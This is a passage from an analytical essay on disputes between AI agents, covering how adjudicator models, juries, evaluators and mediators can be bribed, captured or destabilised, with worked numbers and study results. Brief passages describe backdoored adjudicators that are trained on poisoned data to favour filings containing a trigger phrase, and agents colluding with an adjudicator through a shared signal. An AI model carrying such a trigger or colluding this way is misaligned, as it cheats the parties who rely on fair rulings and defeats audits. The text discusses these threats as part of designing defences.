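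Larger penalties for voters raise the amount the briber must lock up. If voters in the minority also lost a deposit of 90, the promise would have to be more than 100 instead of more than 10, and the firm would have to lock up about 1,010, though a successful attack would still cost it nothing.

Kleros, a blockchain service that draws jurors from its token-holders, relies on appeals to larger juries to resist bribery. The final ruling also determines which jurors in the earlier rounds lose part of their deposits. Suppose the juries have 3, 7, 15 and 31 members, and a briber promises 11 to each juror who votes its way in any round, payable only if the final ruling goes against the briber. If the briber wins the first three rounds and loses the last, it could owe money to 25 jurors from the earlier rounds and up to 15 from the last, or 440 in total. With a single jury of three, it would have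 risked at most 11, because a losing side has at most one juror.

Appeals help only if jurors expect the last jury to be honest. Buterin considers a similar scheme in which each round of voting decides who was right in the previous round. If voters expect an attacker to win a later round, even by paying for the win, they have a reason to side with the attacker in every earlier round. Each appeal also costs money, and an honest party may run out before the briber does.

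A larger jury isn't always more expensive to bribe either. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) studies bribes to the miners who keep a blockchain running. A small miner's choice barely affects whether the attack succeeds, and most of the damage falls on others, so a small bribe may be enough. Newman shows that such bribes can cost much less than the maximum estimated by the economist Eric Budish.

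These arguments assume that voters care only about money. Buterin accepts that voting schemes may work in practice even if unsound in theory, because some people will vote honestly anyway. But replacing the voters with language models doesn't solve the problem, because the person operating a model, such as the operator of a GenLayer validator, might discard its answer and submit the one that pays more.

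### Corrupting an evaluator agent

A single evaluator that controls an escrow payment is an even easier target than a jury. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, lists four ways to corrupt such an evaluator: bribery, duplicate identities, common ownership and substitution.

Bribery works if the bribe exceeds what the evaluator expects to lose. Suppose the evaluator has posted a bond of 50, its future fees are worth 9, and the chance of detection is 20%. It expects to lose 0.2 × 59, or about 12. The data firm would gain 100 by getting an unfinished job approved, so both sides profit from any bribe between 12 and 100. The bond would have to be 491 to deter this, almost five times the value of the job. If the chance of detection were 80%, a bond of 116 would be enough. An evaluator that can approve ten such jobs before anyone checks needs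 a bond about ten times as large.

An attacker can use duplicate identities to dominate the pool from which a system draws its evaluators. Suppose the pool has 20 honest evaluators and the attacker registers 30 more. The attacker's evaluators will then hold a majority on a random panel of three about 65% of the time. Larger panels help only if the attacker has less than half of the pool. With the same 60% share of a large pool, the attacker would control about 83% of 21-member panels. With a 30% share, it would control about 22% of three-member panels but less than 3% of 21-member panels.

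Requiring a bond for each identity makes this attack more expensive. Selecting evaluators in proportion to their bonds would also remove the advantage of splitting one bond among many identities, but it would favour whoever has the most money.

Under common ownership, the same party runs both the evaluator and the provider, so no bribe is needed. In a substitution attack, the attacker sees a pending blockchain transaction that assigns an evaluator and gets its own transaction processed first, so that its own evaluator receives the job. Choosing evaluators with verifiable randomness, which anyone can check but nobody can predict, protects against substitution, but somebody still has to check who is behind each evaluator to detect common ownership.

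Mao and colleagues also suggest monitoring for evaluators with unusual approval rates. This works best against repeated fraud, since one false approval among hundreds of honest ones would hardly change the rate.

None of these attacks is known to have happened, and Mao and colleagues count collusion with evaluators among the more speculative threats in their survey. The lack of known cases is not very reassuring, though, because there has been little to steal. ERC-8183 was designed in response to about $3 million in unprotected transactions between agents on one platform, an unaudited figure.

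### How firms get favourable arbitrators

The best measurements of capture come from human arbitration, where firms have gained an advantage without bribing anyone. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, studied 4,699 US disputes between investors and financial advisers from 1998 to 2019. FINRA, the body that regulates US brokers, sends both sides a random list of arbitrators. Each side strikes some names and ranks the rest, and the arbitrator with the best combined rank gets the case.

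Arbitrators differ considerably in how much they award. One who is one standard deviation more industry-friendly awards 14 percentage points less of the amount claimed, or $33,600 less in the median case, where the claim was $240,000.

Industry-friendly arbitrators were 50% more likely to get a case than consumer-friendly ones. If both sides knew the arbitrators equally well, leaning towards the industry would not help an arbitrator get selected, because each side would strike those who favoured the other. In 536 cases, Egan and colleagues could compare the arbitrators on the original list with those selected, and they found that firms were better at eliminating unfavourable names. This advantage grew as firms gained experience and shrank when the consumer had a lawyer who specialised in arbitration, which suggests that it comes from better information.

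Selection also affects how arbitrators decide. They earn money only from the cases they hear, so they have a reason to keep firms from striking their names. Suppose every arbitrator thinks a fair award is 60, but firms strike whoever awards the most. An arbitrator who awards 59 is then safer than one who awards 60, so the others have a reason to go down to 58, and so on, with only their sense of fairness to stop the decline.

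Egan and colleagues use a model of this process to estimate that awards would average $60,000 more if neither side had any say in choosing the arbitrator. About 60% of the difference comes from firms' skill at striking names, and 40% from the whole pool of arbitrators leaning toward firms, which even a well-informed consumer can't avoid. These estimates depend on the model, so they are less certain than the measured difference in selection rates.

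Some reforms that seem helpful would leave consumers worse off. Doubling arbitrators' pay would reduce average awards by $45,000, because arbitrators would have more to gain from pleasing firms. Letting each side strike more arbitrators' names would also hurt consumers.

If both sides are well informed, the same competition pushes arbitrators towards the middle. Two companies whose agents arbitrate every week may therefore be fairly safe. A dispute between a platform and a seller new to arbitration is more like one between a brokerage firm and an investor.

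### Who trains, updates and pays for the model?

Replacing human arbitrators with a model shifts the need for fees to the model's supplier. If large platforms decide which model to name in their arbitration clauses, suppliers have a reason to please platforms, just as FINRA's arbitrators have a reason to please brokers.

Arbitration providers have faced such accusations before. In 2009, Minnesota's attorney general sued the National Arbitration Forum, alleging that it had concealed its ties to the debt-collection industry. Egan and colleagues note that the forum stopped administering consumer arbitration that year.

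A model can also inherit a bias from past awards. Suppose unbiased arbitrators would have awarded an average of 60, but the awards used for training average 52 because the arbitrators wanted firms to choose them again. A model that learns to reproduce those awards will also average 52. Comparing its awards with those of human arbitrators won't reveal the bias, because the two will match.

This kind of bias is probably less common in the construction awards that the American Arbitration Association used to train its AI Arbitrator than in consumer awards, since both sides of a construction dispute are often experienced companies. The association could check by comparing awards from cases where both sides had arbitrated before with awards from cases where only one had.

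Updates can also allow capture. If the supplier changes a model after the parties agree to it, they no longer have the adjudicator they tested. A contract can name an exact version, but suppliers retire old models, so it should also state who chooses the replacement. Otherwise, whoever makes that choice could favour one side without interfering in any individual case.

Someone with access to the training data could plant a bias that is harder to detect. Mao and colleagues warn that a trading agent trained on poisoned data may behave normally until a particular phrase appears. An adjudicator could have the same flaw, deciding ordinary cases correctly but ruling for any party whose filing contains the phrase.

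How the supplier gets paid also matters. Egan and colleagues suggest that paying arbitrators a flat wage, with less money tied to each case, could reduce their bias towards firms. The equivalent for AI would be a fixed annual fee, paid by both sides of the market, regardless of how many cases a platform sends.

### When the adjudicator and a party use the same model

The supplier of an adjudicator may also sell the agents that argue before it. If the adjudicator favours text from its own model family, one side gains an unintended advantage. Deliberate collusion would be more serious. A supplier might train its agents to use a phrase that its adjudicator recognises, or two copies of a model might settle on the same signal because they reason alike. There is much less evidence for such collusion than for models favouring familiar text.

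Even a small unintended bias could help the supplier of the adjudicator's model. Suppose a party that uses the same model is 5 percentage points more likely to win, which is worth 5 units in a dispute over 100. A party will then switch to that model if switching costs it less than 5 per dispute. Once both sides have switched, neither has an advantage, but the supplier has two more customers, so it has little commercial reason to remove the bias.

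An independent tester could check for the bias by having two models write the submissions for a set of cases, then repeating the same cases with the models on opposite sides. If the adjudicator is neutral between the models, the average award should stay the same.

### Choosing an adjudicator

How much protection each side gets from vetoing adjudicators depends on the procedure and on what the parties know. In *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight (2014) compare the common procedure, veto-rank, with shortlisting, an alternative they devised.

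Under veto-rank with five candidates, each side strikes two and ranks the other three, without seeing the other side's choices. The remaining candidate with the best combined rank wins. Suppose the seller's agent ranks five models in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the buyer's agent ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, 5. If both are honest, they strike 4 and 5 and end up with 1 or 2. But the seller's agent may strike 2 and 4 to improve the chances of model 1, while the buyer's agent strikes 1 and 4. That leaves 3 and 5, so they get model 3, although both prefer 1 and 2 to it.

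Under shortlisting, one side picks three of the five models and the other side chooses from those three. In this example, if the seller's agent goes first, it should shortlist models 1, 4 and 5, and the buyer's agent will choose model 1. If the buyer's agent goes first, the outcome is model 2. Going first is an advantage here, so the parties could toss a coin to decide who does.

de Clippel and colleagues tested the two procedures on 158 students, who earned between nothing and $1 per round depending on which option won. In the table, a bad outcome is one that gave a player one of its two least-preferred options or that both players would have swapped for the same alternative.

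| Players' preferences | Honest choices under veto-rank | Bad outcomes under veto-rank | Bad outcomes under shortlisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Completely opposed** | 50% | 27% | 18% |
| **Opposed only on the top two** | 43% | 9% | 3% |
| **Opposed on first choice, with an obvious compromise** | 31% | 12% | 11% |
| **Partly opposed throughout** | 26% | 21% | 10% |

Shortlisting did better in every case, though the difference in the third row was not statistically significant. Veto-rank still did worse after practice. Among students who faced the last set of preferences in the final ten of 40 rounds, veto-rank gave a player one of their two worst options 24% of the time, compared with 6% for shortlisting.

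In this experiment, both players knew each other's preferences. If only the firm knows how the candidates behave, shortlisting can give it even more control. If an uninformed consumer shortlists three of five models at random, the firm's favourite will be on the list 60% of the time, and the firm will choose it. Under random assignment, the firm would get its favourite only 20% of the time. Mutual choice therefore suits experienced parties, but random assignment is better when one side knows much more than the other.

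### Making capture less profitable

Random assignment protects the parties only if the draw is random and the pool is sound. FINRA had Ernst & Young check that its arbitrator lists were random, but such a check can't detect a pool that favours one side. Someone independent of the firms also has to decide which models enter the pool.

Auditors can test an AI adjudicator far more thoroughly than a human arbitrator. In Egan and colleagues' data, the arbitrator in an average case had handled only four consumer disputes, too few to measure bias precisely. An auditor could give an AI adjudicator 1,000 test cases, of which buyers and sellers should each win half. Chance would rarely move the sellers' share more than about 3 percentage points from 50%, so a larger difference would suggest bias. At half a cent a case, the test would cost $5, so the auditor could repeat it after every update. But the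 test would miss a hidden phrase that triggers a false ruling unless one of the cases contained it. If the supplier picks and pays the auditor, the auditor may also have a reason to please the supplier.

An attacker gains less by capturing one model on a panel if the models come from different suppliers. Suppose an attacker controls one member of a three-model panel, and the other two are each right 90% of the time with independent errors. The attacker gets the wrong award it wants whenever at least one of the others makes a mistake, which happens 19% of the time. If it controlled a sole adjudicator, it would succeed every time. This protection weakens if the suppliers' products share an underlying model, because one attack might compromise them all. Mao and colleagues give a similar warning about agents that jointly approve payments.

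An appeal to a human outside the system reduces the gain from capturing the adjudicator because it can reverse a wrong award. A court is particularly useful because the parties usually can't choose the judge, and judges often earn a fixed salary. In the first example, an attacker gained 40 from each wrong award and needed 18 of them to cover its expected costs of 700. If appeals reversed 90% of those awards, the average gain would drop to 4 and the attacker would need 175 wrong awards.

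This assumes that losers appeal, but an appeal that costs 10 isn't worth filing to recover 8. An attacker could therefore take 8 from each of 88 disputes and still profit. Regular audits would defend against this better, because a bias too small for any one loser to contest can still show up in the average.

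## Do outcomes last when many agents adapt and form groups?

Most of the disputes so far have had two sides. With three or more agents, two may have reason to reject an award together even if no agent would reject it alone.

### Three agents and 100 units

Suppose three data firms, A, B and C, share a cleaning contract worth 100 units a month, and any two could do the work without the third. They ask an adjudicator to divide the money, and it awards each firm 33.3. No firm gains by leaving on its own, because it would get nothing. But A and B can leave together, do the work and take 50 each.

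C can then offer A 60 to switch partners and keep 40 for itself. That leaves B with nothing, so B offers C 50, and so on. No award can stop this. For every pair to stay, A and B must receive at least 100 between them, and so must A and C, and B and C. Each firm belongs to two of these pairs, so adding the three conditions shows that the awards would have to total at least 150, but only 100 is available.

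In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no group can improve on for its members. In this example the core is empty. The Bondareva–Shapley theorem, which Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley proved independently in the 1960s, gives the condition for this. It uses timetables in which agents divide their time among different groups, and every member of a group gives it the same share of their time. The core is empty if some timetable produces more than all the agents could produce by working together full-time. Here, each pair could work together half the time, which would occupy every firm fully and produce 3 × ½ × 100 = 150.

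If each pair of firms could earn only 60 without the third, the same timetable would produce 90. No pair would then gain by rejecting equal awards, because each pair would already be receiving 66.7.

When the core is empty, an award lasts only if the firms commit not to break away. A pair that leaves gains what the third firm would have received. With equal awards, that gain is 33.3, so a bond of 17 from each firm is enough to deter a pair, which would forfeit 34. With awards of 60, 20 and 20, the two smaller firms would gain 60 by leaving, so their bonds would have to exceed 30 each. Equal awards need the smallest bonds, even if one firm did most of the work.

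The firms also have to post these bonds before any pair has made a private deal, because once A and B have agreed to work together, they have no reason to sign. Before then, a firm that thinks all pairs are equally likely to form has a two-thirds chance of getting 50, or 33.3 on average. A binding equal division gives it the same amount without the risk or the haggling.

### Mediators that can hold a group together

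The same problem arises when agents delegate their actions to a mediator. In a strong mediated equilibrium, all the agents delegate, and no group of them can do better by acting for themselves. If A and B leave, the mediator controls only C, and C can't stop them from finishing the job.

A mediator can succeed when the remaining agents can make leaving unprofitable. In the earlier pool game, three agents can each put 1 unit into a pool that grows by half, and each gets 1.5 if all contribute. Suppose the mediator contributes only if everyone delegates. If two agents leave, the mediator holds back the third agent's unit. The two then end up with 2 units between them whether or not they contribute, because each unit they put in returns half a unit to each of them. They would have had 3 if they had stayed. The three agents can't all get more than 1.5 by leaving together either, so no group has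 a reason to leave.

Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that mediators can achieve this kind of stability in "a rich class of settings". In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz (2007) compare mediators with different amounts of information and find a natural class that can make fair and efficient outcomes stable against groups of agents acting together in a very wide range of games.

But neither result covers every game. The earlier guarantee for symmetric games applies only when agents leave one at a time, and no mediator can keep the three data firms together even though their positions are symmetric. Checking for group deviations also gets harder as the number of agents grows, since 25 agents can form more than 33 million groups. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* left the problem to future work for this reason.

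### Replacing the mediator with messages

Agents that don't trust any available mediator can sometimes replace one by exchanging messages. Suppose three firms value a job at 40, 60 and 80 and want to know the average without revealing their own figures. Each firm splits its figure into three random parts, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. The first firm might split 40 into 15, 5 and 20. Each firm then adds up the three parts it holds and announces only the total. If the totals are 50, 50 and 80, their sum is 180 and the average is 60.

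A firm that announces a false total can spoil the result, so these methods need enough honest participants. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2008) calculates how many are needed when *k* agents may collude for profit and another *t* may behave in any way, because they are faulty, hostile or have unknown aims. The colluders must not be able to gain, and the *t* agents must not be able to harm the others.

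The first five rows of the table give their results. The last row is for networks in which messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive. *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (Geffner and Halpern, 2021) proves that no smaller number is enough in general for these networks. "Approximate" means that an agent might still gain a very small amount by cheating.

| What the agents can rely on | Number of agents must exceed | Needed for 1 colluder and 1 faulty agent | Needed for 2 colluders and 1 faulty agent |
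|---|---|---|---|
| **Private messages** | 3*k* + 3*t* | 7 | 10 |
| **Also known payoffs and a threat that would leave everyone worse off** | 2*k* + 3*t* | 6 | 8 |
| **Messages that reach everyone at once (approximate)** | 2*k* + 2*t* | 5 | 7 |
| **Cryptography (approximate)** | *k* + 3*t* | 5 | 6 |
| **Cryptography and a trusted directory of keys (approximate)** | *k* + *t* | 3 | 4 |
| **Private messages with unlimited delays** | 4*k* + 4*t* | 9 | 13 |

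With fewer agents, the method fails in some games but may still work in others. The formulas count agents rather than owners, so applying them requires knowing who controls each agent. If one firm secretly runs three of seven agents, those three can collude, and the formula in the first row would require ten agents to withstand that.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that agents who use their methods in place of a mediator must still trust that nobody can intercept their messages and, in some cases, trust the directory that links each key to its owner. They argue that people whose alliances change constantly may find these conditions easier to accept than hiring an auditor they all trust.

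Messages can replace only part of what an adjudicator does. In these models, the mediator collects private information and tells the agents what to do, and the agents then act for themselves. An adjudicator may also need to count the duplicates in a database or make the loser pay, which can't be done by exchanging messages alone.

### Why large numbers can help

A mediator that only gives advice could collect everyone's private information, calculate an equilibrium and recommend an action to each agent. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* explains why this simple design is fragile. If one agent opts out, the mediator may calculate the equilibrium of the wrong game or switch to a different equilibrium, and so change its advice to everyone else. An agent could therefore opt out just to change what the others do.

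The paper's solution is to limit how much any one agent's report can affect the advice to others. It uses a form of differential privacy, a technique that adds randomness to a calculation so that no individual's data has much influence on the result. The outcome is only approximately an equilibrium, but the error shrinks towards zero as the number of agents grows.

This works only if each agent has little effect on any other agent's payoff, as when drivers use a navigation app. It does not work when a firm can take half of a 100-unit contract from its partner.

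### Agents that learn whether to delegate

Agents that learn by trial and error may never find a good equilibrium, even if one exists. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* tested this in 2021 with simple learning programs. It compared a punishing mediator, which directs delegating agents to hurt the others, with a milder design called a Pareto mediator.

Each agent tells the Pareto mediator what it would do on its own and whether it wants to delegate. The mediator calculates what everyone would get from those actions, then looks for a combination of actions that is better for the agents that delegated, without making any of them worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, if two agents that would both have defected delegate, each gets a payoff of 2 instead of 1. If only one agent delegates, the mediator changes nothing.

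Delegating to a Pareto mediator is therefore never worse than acting alone when there are two agents, but it can be when there are more, because an agent may do better by staying out while the others cooperate. The design also rewards aggressive starting positions. If one agent intends to defect and the other to cooperate, the mediator has to leave the payoffs at 3 and 0, because any change would lower the defector's payoff.

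In one experiment, two agents gathered apples that grew faster if someone cleaned a nearby river. The agents learned to delegate to the Pareto mediator every time, but never to the punishing one. When one agent tried delegating to the punishing mediator, the other usually hadn't, and the punishment hurt both. A harsh penalty may support cooperation once everyone has joined, but it can discourage agents from joining.

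The right to opt out also protected agents from a mediator that misjudged what they wanted. In a simulation based on Yelp restaurant ratings, diners had strong private preferences that the mediator couldn't see. The Pareto mediator still did better than no mediator, and much better than a planner that assigned every diner to a restaurant.

*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained the mediator alongside the agents. One of its tests used a version of the pool game in which contributions double. If all three agents contribute, each gains 1. If only two agents join the mediator, and it maximises their combined payoff, it will contribute for both. Those two then gain ⅓ each, while the third gains 4/3, more than the 1 it would get by joining.

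The mediator can remove this advantage by contributing with probability ¾ when only two agents have joined. The third agent then gains ¾ × 4/3 = 1 by staying out, the same as by joining. The researchers trained a second mediator to take account of what agents could gain inside and outside the group, and it learned a probability of 0.77, very close to ¾. The table shows the agents' average payoffs, on a scale where 0 means nobody contributes and 1 means everyone does.

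| Number of agents | No mediator | Mediator that maximises its members' total | Mediator that also considers the gain from staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 0.012 | 0.652 | 0.891 |
| **10** | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.827 |
| **25** | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.817 |

Scores were also higher when agents had to commit for longer. In a ten-turn version with three agents, the more careful mediator scored 0.48 when agents could leave after every turn and 0.99 when they had to commit for the whole game. With whole-game commitment, even the simpler mediator scored 0.96.

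A mediator can also lose an agent by asking it to give up too much. In another game, the highest total payoff came from an outcome that gave one agent 5 and the other nothing, though the second agent could get 1 by refusing to take part. The simpler mediator chose this outcome, so the second agent stayed out. The careful mediator chose it only about 40% of the time and otherwise gave each agent 2. The second agent therefore averaged about 1.2, which was enough for it to join.

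Later tests were less favourable to trained mediators. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, ran the published code on a prisoner's dilemma. The simpler mediator did fairly well, but the careful one never settled on cooperation or defection. They suspect that it estimated the agents' payoffs inaccurately. Because they were promoting a competing method, an independent comparison would be more convincing.

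Their method uses no mediator. Each agent proposes its own action, sees what the others have proposed, and accepts or rejects the whole plan. The plan is binding if everyone accepts it; otherwise, all the agents act freely. In the pool game, agents accepted more than 99% of joint plans, even in groups of ten. Agents that could commit to several steps at once also learned to take turns in a game where any single step that helped one agent hurt the other.

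The simulation itself carried out the accepted plans, which an escrow program or a court would have to do in a real market. Current language models may also need less training to reach such agreements, since the models Tewolde and colleagues tested could propose mediators and vote on them from written instructions alone. But none of these experiments showed what happens when agents form groups to exploit the mediator.

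### An arbiter for a radio network

Agents can also unsettle an outcome just by reacting to each other. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, studied this in a mobile-phone cell, using working network software and a simulated radio link. The network operator imposes their arbiter without the agents' agreement, so it is not an arbitrator in the usual sense. But it has to deal with agents that keep asking for changes, as any long-running arbitration scheme would.

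The cell has 51 blocks of radio capacity, managed by two agents that don't know about each other. A service agent sets the maximum number of blocks for each of two users, one of whom needs short delays. An energy agent lowers the cap on total capacity when it detects unused blocks. If the service agent adds spare capacity to shorten the delays, the energy agent treats it as waste and cuts the cap. The delays then grow, and the service agent requests more capacity.

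Slow feedback makes this worse. Each agent acts every five seconds, but a change takes about seven seconds to show up in the measurements. Suppose the service agent has 22 blocks, needs 26 and adds 2 at a time. It moves to 24 immediately and to 26 at five seconds. At ten seconds, its measurements still reflect 24 blocks, so it moves to 28, two more than it needs.

The arbiter accepts a proposed change only if it passes three checks:

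- **Capacity:** The two users' limits must fit under the cap, the cap must fit within the cell, and the user who needs short delays must keep a minimum share.
- **Minimum wait:** Nobody has changed the same setting in the past eight seconds.
- **Minimum size:** The change must be at least one block.

If proposals conflict, the arbiter puts restoring a user's service first and saving energy last. In the example, the minimum wait would block the move at five seconds. At ten seconds the agent would see the true effect of 24 blocks, move to 26 and stop there. The minimum size keeps the agents from making tiny corrections forever.

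Natanzi and Tang claim that under these rules the changes must eventually stop, provided the wait is longer than the feedback delay and the minimum size is no larger than the agents' normal steps. They argue that each accepted change improves the most important unmet goal without harming a more important one, and that this can't continue forever because the number of possible settings is finite. They claim only that the system will stop at settings that satisfy the capacity limits, which may not be the best ones.

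The paper gives only a sketch of the proof, and one step looks weak. It assumes that the arbiter would reject any change that harmed a more important goal, because such a change would break a capacity limit. But the limits don't cover delays, so a change could satisfy them all and still make a user's delays too long. The proof also assumes that the agents' goals stay fixed, but new traffic or a retrained agent could start the adjustments again.

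Natanzi and Tang ran each of four set-ups five times, with two surges in traffic per run. The last two rows show how often each user's service missed its target.

| | Fixed settings, no agents | Service agent alone | Both agents, no arbiter | Both agents with arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Movement in the cap after the first 40 seconds (blocks)** | 0 | 0 | 8.4 | 0.4 |
| **Movement in the protected user's limit after the first 40 seconds (blocks)** | 0 | 19.0 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
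| **Other user's connection too slow** | 0.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% | 0.3% |
| **Protected user's delay too long** | 82.8% | 81.7% | 84.5% | 92.9% |

The arbiter nearly stopped the cap from moving and protected the other user's connection. However, the service agent slowed that connection even more often when it ran alone, so the conflict between the agents doesn't explain the slowdown. Fixed settings matched or nearly matched the arbiter on the first three measures and did better on delays. The main benefit of running the agents was a lower cap, which settled at about 44 blocks instead of 48.

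The protected user's delays were too long in every set-up, mostly because the simulator is slow and erratic, but they were worst with the arbiter. When Natanzi and Tang held the settings at the arbiter's final values, the delay was still too long 87.0% of the time. They could not fully explain the remaining gap of about 6 percentage points.

One limitation of the design is that once the two users' limits add up to the cap, the service agent can't raise either limit until the energy agent raises the cap. Letting an agent propose both changes together would solve this. An adjudicator that considers one contract term at a time could leave two firms stuck in the same way if neither will change the price until the other changes the deadline.

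The experiment is also weak evidence for the minimum wait. Of the 548 proposals the arbiter rejected, 537 failed the capacity check, 11 failed the wait, and none failed the minimum size. Some of the 537 might also have failed the wait, but the experiment did not test each check on its own, so the wait's contribution is unknown.

Both agents followed simple fixed rules, and a learning agent might exploit the eight-second lock on a setting after any accepted change. An energy agent could make a small cut just before the service agent was due to act, which would stop the service agent from changing that setting until the lock ended. A contract that allowed the price to be reopened only once a month would have a similar weakness, because the firm that reopened it first would block the other.

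### When the adjudicator changes

Agents that have learned to predict an adjudicator have to start again when its model changes. Suppose an agent needs to see 100 similar awards to predict well, and the service publishes 20 a month. If the service updates its model every three months, no version lasts the five months the agent needs. The parties' final offers then stay far apart, however consistent each version is. Like changes to the radio network, updates should come more slowly than the agents learn.

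An announced update can also affect when agents file. Suppose the current version would award the data firm 60 and the next would award it 68. With a discount factor of 0.9 a month, an award of 68 next month is worth 61.2 today, so the data firm's agent has a reason to delay, while the retailer is better off with an immediate decision. If the update is two months away, the later award is worth 55.1, and the data firm's agent files now. A contract that names an exact version avoids this problem too.

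If a service trains new versions on its own awards, small errors can accumulate. Suppose the right award averages 60, but sellers have learned to word their filings in a way that adds 2. The first version awards 62 on average. The second is trained on those awards, and if sellers find another way to add 2, it awards 64. If this happens with every version, the eighth awards 76. Buyers then stop agreeing to arbitration because they expect to pay only 75 in court, 60 for the award and 15 in costs.

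Independently checked awards can limit this drift. The average never rises above 64 if they make up half of the training data for each new version, but it approaches 70 if they make up only a fifth. The service should keep a fixed set of test cases with independently decided awards and run every version on them. Comparing each version only with the previous one would miss the drift, because the average never rises by more than 2 at a time.

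Competition between arbitration services can also push awards up in sellers' favor. Suppose the data firm, as the seller, writes the arbitration clause and chooses the service. If one service awards sellers 60 on average and another awards 62, the data firm picks the second. The first can win it back by awarding 64. The services can keep raising awards this way until the average reaches about 75, when buyers would leave for court. Sellers can speed this up by acting as a group. If ten data firms each provide 6% of a service's cases, the service can withstand losing any one of them, but not all ten at once.

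Buyers can respond by paying less for the work. If one job in ten leads to a dispute and the award is 15 too high, the clause costs the buyer an average of 1.5 per job. A buyer's agent that knows this will offer 1.5 less, so the data firm gains nothing by choosing a biased service. This works only if services publish their awards in enough detail for an agent to calculate the average. If both sides have to approve the service, one known for favouring sellers will get fewer cases, so it has more reason to compete on price and predictability.
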